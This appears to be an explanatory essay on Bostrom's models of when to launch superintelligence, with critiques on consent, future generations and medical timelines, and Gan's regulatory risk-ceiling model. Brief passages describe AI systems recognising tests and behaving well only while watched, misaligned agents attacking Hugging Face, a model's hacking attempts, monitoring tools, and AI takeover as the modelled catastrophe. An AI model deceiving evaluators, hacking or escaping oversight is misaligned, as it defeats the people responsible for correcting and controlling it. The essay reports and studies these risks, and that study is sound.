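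Binder's threshold has almost the same form as Bostrom's, but Binder uses the 0.1% yearly chance that humanity dies out, while Bostrom uses the 2.5% yearly chance that an individual dies. Switching from Binder's rate to Bostrom's raises the threshold from 1% to nearly 19%. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival and someone who cares mainly about the people now alive could therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about whether to launch at a risk of 10%.

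Faster safety research does not always mean a longer wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for an initial risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 11.9 months |

If safety improves by only 1% a year, waiting usually lets too many people die for a small reduction in risk. If it improves very fast, the work is soon done, so the wait is short. Long waits are justified only when the risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth having. For example, a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year calls for a wait of 35 years. If a 99% risk never falls, people should never launch, because it exceeds the 97% break-even point.

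The simplified 2.5% death rate gives the right average lifespan but makes deaths come too soon. In the model, 22% of people would die during a ten-year delay, compared with 8% in Barnett's estimate. Using the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year lowers the threshold from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the best wait for a 20% risk from eight months to nearly 11 years. The death rate would climb as today's population aged, which would shorten that wait somewhat, but the wait would still be years.

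### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three things people may care about besides how long they live. The table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
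| Life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The discount rate here represents pure impatience. Most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future, so discounting reduces the value of the long life far more than the value of the life people already expect. At 3% a year, the long life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and an ordinary one about 18, so people would be risking their ordinary life for something less than twice as good, rather than 35 times as good. In the now-or-never model, this alone lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44%. When safety improves with time, discounting lengthens the wait.

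A better life after launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. If the risk today is 50%, making life ten times as good instead of twice as good reduces the wait from 6.7 years to 4.1. Making it infinitely good would reduce the wait only to about 3.6 years. When life after launch is good enough, the quality of life now hardly affects the decision, which then depends on the chance of reaching that better life. A few years of safety work still improve that chance. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, launching immediately would be right only if the risk were below about 34%.

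Expecting better lives also reverses the effect of impatience. If people expect only longer lives, impatient people should wait longer, because they have less to gain from the distant future. If they also expect much better lives, impatient people should wait less, because they want the improvement to start soon. For a 50% risk and a life twice as good, the wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%.

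The last row allows for caution. So far a 1,400-year life has counted as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one, but few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Bostrom models this with a standard formula from economics in which each further year adds a little less value than the one before. A number written γ determines how quickly the added value falls. Jones's model also uses γ, but applies it to consumption instead of years of life. Bostrom sets γ at 0.26, based on studies by health economists. Doubling one's remaining life then makes it about 1.67 times as good, so a person would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double it, compared with 50% if every year counted equally.

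That is only mildly cautious, so the waits grow by no more than a year or two. A higher estimate from the same research, 0.35, lowers the acceptable risk of death from 40% to about 36% and lengthens the wait for a 50% risk from 8.4 to 9.0 years. A reader who would refuse even a 30% chance of death for a second lifetime is more cautious than either estimate implies.

In the version with all three additions, people who waited 8 or 12 years for the best launch date would still be accepting about a one in five chance that everyone dies. An initial risk of 50% falls to 20.6% by that date, and an initial risk of 80% falls to 21.4%. If safety work halved the risk every year, the risk at launch would be about 4%.

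### A pause once the system exists

The argument so far treats superintelligence as something people could launch today. A more realistic model has two stages. The first lasts until a system is technically ready, and the second is any deliberate pause before people use it widely. Bostrom thinks the second is easier to control, because the length of the first depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition between companies.

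A month of the second stage may also buy more safety. Before the system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can run the real system in confinement, look for the ways it fails, and use its own abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers use up the easiest improvements. The model divides it into four periods:

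| Time since the system became ready | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | 2% |

On this schedule the risk falls by about 30% in the first 3.6 months and by nearly half within 1.3 years. If such a system existed today, and progress in the third period was 5% a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each pause ends when a period does, because the risk then starts to fall much more slowly. An initial risk of 50% would have fallen to about 26% by launch.

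If the system is still some years away, the model can also imply that it is better to build it sooner. Suppose building it would normally take ten years, during which the risk falls by 5% a year. If people could choose, they would do best to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. This holds whether a launch today would carry a 20% or a 50% risk. A year of research before the system exists cuts the risk by only 5%, so it is better to quickly reach the more productive months after it is built. Dwarkesh Patel prefers a late pause to an immediate one for a similar reason.

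This result depends almost entirely on the windfall, and the percentages behind it are assumptions. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. If a month of work on the finished system is worth several months of work beforehand, the best time to pause is once the system is finished. If the windfall turned out to be small, there would be much less reason to hurry to reach that stage.

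### Changing death rates

The death rate may also change around the time the system becomes ready. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to rise than fall in the short run, because nearly finished systems could help people make biological weapons or drive rival countries to war, while new medicines would still have to go through trials. Doubling the death rate to 5% a year shortens the pauses, though not by much. For a system that exists today, the pause for a 20% risk drops from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

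An anti-ageing breakthrough that did not need superintelligence would have the opposite effect. If people became confident that they could cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could delay the launch for 50 years while facing roughly the risk of death that comes with less than ten years of waiting today. They could decide to wait before the breakthrough arrived, as long as they expected it.

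Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system is ready. If the system exists today and the risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. With a 99% risk and the lower discount rate, it reaches 43 years. People who face so little risk of dying can wait longer, but those who want a better life soon would still launch eventually.

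### Letting tests decide

Bostrom's last model drops the earlier models' assumption that people know how dangerous the system is. When the system becomes ready, its risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, with equal probability. Safety work reduces the risk on the same schedule as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

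One test does little to distinguish a system with a 10% risk, which passes nine times in ten, from one with a 20% risk, which passes eight times in ten. It is much better at exposing a very dangerous system. By the first test, the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. After several tests, people will usually know whether the system's risk is near the high or low end of the range.

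With tests, the best plan is to let the results determine when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. For a system that becomes ready today, the average wait is 1.4 years if its true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Without tests, people would have to choose the same launch date in both cases.

Testing can make the average launch earlier or later. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both cases because they stop waiting once a system keeps passing its tests.

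Bostrom adds that tests are of little use unless those in charge will act on the results. The tests also have to measure what they are supposed to measure. The model leaves out the possibility that a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which Anthropic's researchers already have to worry about with current AI systems.

### Priority to the worst off

The average of 40 more years of life covers people with very different life expectancies. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under the threshold formula a person who expects to live 10 more years should accept a launch at a risk of 48%, while a person who expects to live 60 more should wait until the risk falls to 13%. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or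 miserable should want superintelligence sooner.

Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. If a government gave the worst off extra weight, the best launch date would be earlier. The young populations of poor countries don't necessarily favor a later date, because people there also die younger, and Bostrom argues that on average they have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

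How far the launch date moves depends on who counts as badly off. If the badly off are the people with the fewest years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come even sooner. If they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get extra weight, and most of them would prefer to wait. Bostrom rejects this second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a better claim merely for having lived less so far, since without the dose both would die at 30.

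A bigger challenge is the view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best wait before launch significantly longer. On this view, a 1,400-year life loses much of its value, and a failed launch would deprive the young of the full life that the old have already had.

Bostrom answers that old age seems to add little because it now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, all of which superintelligence might prevent. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study he cites by Tsevat and colleagues (1998), more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that very old people do not want to die soon, which counts against the idea that 70 years of life is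 enough, but it does not show that they would want another thousand years or would risk their grandchildren's lives to get them.

People's concern for their families could change the answer too. Grandparents may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

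Bostrom sums up the practical result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move fast until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then be ready to slow down before they expand it and put it to general use. In most of the models, this final pause lasts months or a few years. This plan differs both from the immediate pause that Senator Sanders wants and from launching as soon as the system works.

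Bostrom does not recommend any policy in the paper. His models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but no company or government controls it, and an attempt to arrange a good pause might produce a bad one. The models use the risk that everyone dies, which Bostrom distinguishes from the risk that a superintelligence is misaligned. A misaligned system might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the figures given here.

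The largest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is future generations. Bostrom had meant to analyse them too, but left them out to limit the paper's length. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that if future lives count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. The 2026 paper does not withdraw that conclusion. In replies to readers, Bostrom declined to defend the person-affecting view as correct, and described it as one possible part of a more complicated morality. Bostrom also wrote that if people could somehow become safe both as individuals and as a civilisation, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

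## Objections to the life-extension argument

Bostrom's models count only people alive now, and that choice affects the result more than any number in them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) mainly takes the impersonal view, which also counts possible future lives. In the paper's scenario, people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its 10 trillion stars supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there. Every second of delay in reaching that future would then mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

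Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, even though the losses from delay seem to be an overwhelming reason for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

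By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause loses one part in 100 million of the future, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.000001 percentage points. In a calculation that counts only people alive now, Matthew Barnett finds that the same pause has to cut the risk by about 8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### Future people

The table shows how long people should wait to launch a superintelligence if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The middle column uses Damon Binder's assumption that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. The last column uses the assumptions that there are no other dangers and that the future lasts a billion years.

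| Risk today | Counting only people alive now | Humanity's survival, with other dangers | Humanity's survival, without other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years | 147 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years | 160 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 169 years |

Safety research is unlikely to keep up the pace assumed in the last column for more than a century, so that column shouldn't be taken literally. But even in the middle column, the result changes from an immediate launch to a 16-year wait.

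The 2003 paper anticipated this split, noting that someone who counts only existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because they have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. The 2026 models quantify that trade-off. In a note introducing them, Bostrom says that the matching analysis for future generations "might never get done". Häggström objects to these priorities because a catastrophe might come before that analysis is finished.

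Barnett rejects the impersonal argument because nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and hardly anyone would support a terrible war for its benefits in the distant future. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

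This objection works against most claims about the far future, but extinction is an exception. If everyone dies, there will be no later generations, and that is easy to predict. It is much harder to predict whether a pause would prevent extinction or only postpone it. On the impersonal view, postponing it by ten years achieves very little, so Barnett is right to ask for evidence that the reduction in risk would last.

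Barnett also argues that an AI that killed everyone would survive and might settle the galaxies itself. It would replace us, rather than ending intelligent life on Earth as an asteroid could. If the AIs' lives were as valuable as ours, the loss would be about 8 billion lives instead of 10²³. Critics reply that the AIs might not be conscious, so there might be nobody to enjoy their civilisation. Barnett sees no reason to think that only biological brains can have moral value. Even if he is right, conscious machines could be miserable, or care about nothing we would recognise as worthwhile. His argument lowers the loss from a catastrophe (*L*) only to the extent that a person is confident the AIs' future would be good.

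The philosopher David Thorstad questions how long humanity's future would be. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he argues that cutting existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if we live in a "time of perils", a fairly short period of high risk followed by a very long one with a risk below 1% a century. He examines three arguments that we do and finds none convincing. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, humanity could expect to last only about another 1,000 years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify delaying superintelligence by about ten years, not 10 million. However, a successful superintelligence might itself end the time of perils by helping to prevent wars and pandemics, which would again make it extremely important for the launch to go well.

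The impersonal view does not always favour slower development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting technological progress is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Faster progress can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises overall risk is usually above zero and may be high. Their result concerns technology in general, so AI could still be advancing faster than that rate.

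### A risk to everyone or death for most

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in the models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter took this literally, so that in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people so the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. The commenter added that the gamble is even worse than the killing if future generations matter at all, because the surviving 3% could have children, while the gamble would probably leave nobody alive.

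Bostrom answered that the 97% is only a break-even point. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery that decided who died would also produce very unequal outcomes, which some people care about even if everyone had the same chance of dying.

He is right about the 97%, but the commenter's objection also applies to his later models. Under those models, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people should launch when it reaches 32%. On the commenter's comparison, this is like killing a third of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is weak here, because a company that launches such a system is doing something it knows may kill everyone. Equality is also a strange reason to prefer the gamble, because a failure would make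 people's outcomes equal only by killing everyone.

If we accept this objection, raising average life expectancy is not enough to justify an action that may kill people who would otherwise have lived, though the numbers in the models stay the same.

Other readers worried about outcomes worse than extinction, such as a few powerful people using a superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude. One reply was that machines would do all the work better, so nobody would profit from forced labour. But people have also mistreated others because they enjoyed dominating them, and life-extending medicine could prolong the victims' suffering.

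The earlier formula can include this possibility. If one failed launch in ten led to 1,400-year lives as bad as those after a successful launch would be good, the threshold for launching would fall from 18.6% to about 17%. If every failure were that bad, it would fall to 9.3%.

### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everybody in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

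In the reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, Häggström finds it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom does not mention consent, and calls the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum. Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but nobody could carry out a large project if every person affected had a veto. Without that veto, some people face the risk whether they agree or not. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

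Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. One accelerationist commenter compared a government that pauses AI to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. An opponent replied that the disease kills the patient, and that people have no right to a cure that no one has discovered. People can sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer, but they can't sue a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found the cure.

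Neither comparison fits well. A scientist who retires chooses to stop, while a ban stops people who want to continue. A surgeon's operation endangers only the patient, and some countries let dying patients try unproven drugs partly because the patients bear most of the risk themselves. A superintelligence launched for their sake would also endanger everybody else. A delay leaves old and sick people with a danger they already faced, while a launch creates a new danger for others. Consent therefore matters more for a launch than for a delay, though the delay is not harmless.

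A vote would not remove the conflict, because young people outnumber old ones and could choose a delay that many older people would not survive. Bostrom raises a similar concern about the people in charge. If they are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait, though competition would probably prevent an endless delay.

Häggström's condition limits who may take the gamble, without changing the chance of catastrophe or the value of a longer life. A launch could therefore raise everyone's life expectancy and still be wrong. The condition also seems far from being met in the United States, where most adults already think AI is developing too fast.

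### What people want

A count of healthy years leaves out other things people want. One commenter listed happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and even a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people want such things. He had already argued that concern for children and concern for parents roughly cancel out, but no similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

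Another commenter imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they died, and argued that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, though nobody alive would lose a year of life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave later generations in debt. Both can be right, because people can care about future generations but care more about themselves.

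Even limited concern for humanity's survival substantially lowers the risk a person should accept for an immediate launch. In the simple timing model, someone who values humanity's survival as highly as 1,400 years of their own life should launch immediately only if the risk is below about 10%, compared with 18.6% without this concern. If they value it ten times as highly, the limit is about 2%.

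Very long lives may also appeal to people less than the argument assumes. Häggström guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. Only 38% said they would want the treatments themselves and 56% said they would not, although 68% thought that most other people would.

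The question did not specify that the extra decades would be healthy, as they are in Bostrom's scenario, so the answers probably understate the appeal of his version. People may also value extra time more when they have little left. But the answers are still evidence against assuming that everybody wants a much longer life, and stronger evidence against assuming that everybody would risk other people's lives to get one.

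In an online debate about pausing AI, one commenter would accept a year's delay if it cut existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Another thought this threshold tolerated far too much risk, and guessed that society would set it at about 0.01 percentage points.

| Basis for the trade-off | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Barnett's count of lives | 0.8 percentage points |
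| First commenter, all things considered | 0.1 |
| Second commenter's guess about society | 0.01 |
| First commenter, if deaths were the only cost of delay | 0.002 |

The first commenter's figure of 0.1 allows for wars, pandemics and other upheavals that might leave AI in worse hands. Without those dangers, the figure drops to 0.002. The deaths that faster medicine might prevent therefore account for very little of the commenter's reason to hurry.

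The commenter's opponent thought the common-sense figure is closer to 1 percentage point a year, because societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Jones says Americans made an economic sacrifice to avoid Covid-19, which mostly killed older people, and this supports the idea that people care about deaths in old age. But societies spend very little on research into ageing itself. Spending also reflects which dangers people have thought about, so it is a poor guide to what they would choose if they understood the risk from AI.

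A risk that seems tolerable once can become intolerable if people keep taking it. Someone who accepted an extra 1% risk of extinction every year for the sake of faster progress would be accepting a 63% chance of extinction over a century. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. After 35 launches with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

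### Would the cures come quickly?

The argument also depends on a forecast about medicine. As Häggström notes, Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* centres on the idea that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei suggests that this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

A 35-year-old who expected to live to 150 would have 115 years left, far fewer than Bostrom's 1,400. With 115 years in the simple timing model, the threshold for launching falls from 18.6% to 12.5%, and the best wait for a 50% risk rises from 9.4 years to about 13. But 150 need not be the limit. Somebody who gained 50 years from the first treatments might live to receive better ones, and could go on living as long as medicine improved faster than they aged.

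Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle to such rapid progress. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but even in an emergency, American regulators did not authorise it until December. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung disease. It had chosen the molecule by early 2021, but did not publish results from a trial of 71 patients until 2025. Testing whether a drug makes healthy people live longer could take decades, because researchers have to wait to see when the participants die.

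AI might shorten some of this work. Better predictions could rule out bad drugs before they reach patients, and a trial can be smaller and faster if the drug has a very large effect. But the vaccine and the lung drug suggest that designing drugs much faster does not speed up the whole process by the same amount.

A lack of factories and equipment can also delay medical progress. Barnett points out that more medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also required industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He uses this example to argue against speeding up specialised tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, while slowing general AI, because he thinks only general AI could do all the other work that a medical revolution requires. The example supports his view, but it is also a reason to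 expect a delay after general AI arrives, since somebody would still have to build the factories.

A long delay between launch and the arrival of cures would matter more to some people than to others. If the cures took 15 years to reach patients, nearly a third of the people alive at launch would die before then in the simple timing model, and average life expectancy after a successful launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 975. Yet the threshold for launching would barely change, from 18.6% to 18.4%, because each year spent waiting to launch would still postpone the cures by a year.

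Impatient people should react much more strongly to slow medicine. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the same 15-year lag lowers the threshold from 15.1% to 8.8%. The best wait for a 50% risk rises from 11.3 years to about 16.5, so slow trials give these people a good reason to spend more time on safety.

The cures might also never come. If a safe launch has only a 10% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and life expectancy otherwise stays the same, the threshold without discounting is still 14.8%. Even with a 1% chance, it is 4.9%. The thresholds stay this high because even a small chance of living 1,400 years has a high expected value. People who would not give up much for a 1% chance of a very long life have less reason to trust these thresholds.

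Medicine might also greatly lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom modelled a sudden fall in death rates before launch, but a commenter objected that he never estimated how likely this was, despite modelling the pace of safety research in detail. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

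The strength of the life-extension argument depends heavily on how likely ordinary medicine is to make the same breakthrough. If medicine would achieve the same 1,400-year lives in 30 years, nearly half the people alive today would survive until then in the simple model, so average life expectancy without superintelligence would be about 680 years instead of 40. The break-even risk for launching now, compared with never launching, would drop from 97% to 51%. If the medical breakthrough had only a 10% chance, the break-even risk would be about 93%. The argument is therefore strongest if a superintelligence could solve ageing but human researchers could not do so soon.

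### Does the wish to live distort judgment?

Someone who badly wants to avoid death may be too ready to believe that superintelligence will prevent it. Häggström worries about a different source of motivated reasoning in Amodei. He thinks Amodei wants to press ahead mainly out of ambition and a desire for glory, and he fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage him.

The wish for a long life does not reliably make people accelerationists. It can make them more afraid of a catastrophe as well as more hopeful about a cure. *Varieties of Doom* describes a quest to defeat death as the motive behind LessWrong, where many people fear superintelligence. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Häggström, who is 58, should gain more than the average person from an early launch because he has fewer years left, but he calls accelerationism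 "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

One way to check for bias is to ask whether people accept the same reasoning about another technology, such as cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after they die in the hope that future medicine can revive them. On the simplest calculation, a 5% chance of 1,400 more years is worth 70 years, more than most people have left. A failed attempt would not shorten the person's life or endanger anyone else.

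When a commenter raised the comparison with cryonics, Bostrom said there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anybody uses them. He pointed to social obstacles and the prospect of waking up cut off from one's former life. If an accelerationist has not signed up because they doubt that cryonics works, they should be equally demanding about the evidence that superintelligence would let them live for centuries, especially since building it could kill everyone else.

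## Whether delay would buy safety

Bostrom's waiting times depend on how quickly safety work reduces the risk, a rate he had to assume because nobody has measured it. Anyone who favours a pause for other reasons faces the same difficulty, because a pause that leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged (*q* = *p*) loses time and lives without any gain.

### Two sources of danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around this unknown number in a November 2026 paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. During this period, the leading developers divide their computing power between serving customers, making AI systems more capable and making them safer.

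Catastrophe here means that people irreversibly lose control of AI. State hazard is the danger of keeping a model of a given ability in use, since it has more chances each month to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

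Slowing AI development leaves step hazard unchanged but adds months of state hazard, just as a slower climb covers the same stretches but takes more days. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower pace could therefore be more dangerous. In Gan's example, a limit on capability research that extends the period from 18 months to 30 would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

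Safety research can reverse this result, because what researchers learn from one model may protect people from later ones. In the model,

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

where S is the safety knowledge built up so far. Whenever S grows by 0.69, the hazard of every later model halves. A delay is worthwhile if S grows fast enough to outweigh the extra months of exposure.

### A ceiling, a deadline and a year of learning

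Gan imagines a regulator who commits to two limits before learning how productive safety research is. The first caps the monthly hazard at about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. The second is that no level of ability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

The two promises can conflict. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, and reducing it to the ceiling would take nearly six halvings. At the productivity Gan uses as a standard, developers who put all their computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. They have 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the standard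 (17.2 ÷ 30), no schedule can keep both promises.

Gan proposes that developers build no stronger models for up to 12 months and put all their computing power into safety research. They would then follow the development path they would have taken at full speed, up to a year late. After a full year, their computing power would have quadrupled, so the same capability research would take an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest could go to safety research.

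This version of the policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the standard. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the standard productivity. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of AI services. That loss looks small partly because services at full speed are worth nearly 14 times as much over five years as over two.

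| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for (standard = 1) | Can the regulator promise both? | Five-year services lost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of learning first | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning first | 4.1% | 8% |

The remaining risks in the table are based on the lowest productivity the regulator allowed for. If productivity turned out to be standard, the risk after a full 12 months of learning would be only 2%.

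The ceiling alone would give little protection. Developers who stayed exactly at it for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe. The risk under Gan's policy is much lower because the year of learning keeps the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the main inputs to this example, which are judgments rather than measurements, from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group supposes that the period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment, and it offers the risk figures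 "for the sake of example".

Gan derived the standard productivity of safety research from these figures by treating the regulation as a 12-month pause. For the pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Because this calculation assumes that delay makes AI safer, the model cannot show that it does. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumed, developers who simply slow down to stay under the ceiling need 25 months of delay instead of 12, and if it is a quarter as productive, they need 52.

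A 75% risk is also far above the 5% to 10% that AI researchers typically give. Gan reran the example with lower risks and got the same minimum productivities, but only by lowering the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who kept the original ceiling would have an easier task.

The policy also depends on early lessons remaining useful. If half of the knowledge fades as models become more capable, a year of learning at the start is no longer enough to keep both promises, even at the standard productivity. Bostrom wants to pause late, once the real system exists, but in Gan's standard case, starting a 12-month safety pause as early as possible cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge fades, the best start is about nine months in. Even then, waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30%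 to 27%. If these figures are roughly right, whether developers use the time well matters more than exactly when they pause.

The AI Futures Project suggests four ways to slow American companies down:

- a temporary halt, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (such as 70%) and for published safety research (such as 25%)
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
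- a limit on each company's risk, such as 1% a month, which outside assessors would enforce

Gan's ceiling is a version of the last proposal, which the group originally considered ideal but the hardest to carry out. By December the group argued that regulators should not use this method for now, and preferred limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Assessors can check how a company uses its chips more easily than they can estimate the monthly chance that the company will end human control.

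### What is known about safety research

Evidence about the productivity of safety research is indirect because nobody can count the catastrophes it has prevented. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that safety research has become much more productive. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

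Amodei also thinks the need for extra time has grown. He says AI's increasing role in building its successors has made progress much faster since about the summer of 2026. He adds that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. These are reasons to value extra time more than in 2023, but they don't show how much a month of delay would improve safety.

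Some safety work has measurable effects. For example, the safeguards around ChatGPT could cut one model's hacking attempts more than 100-fold. But that figure is about how often a present-day model misbehaves, and nobody knows how to use it to estimate how much the work lowers the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a mixed record. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can understand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team says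 they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

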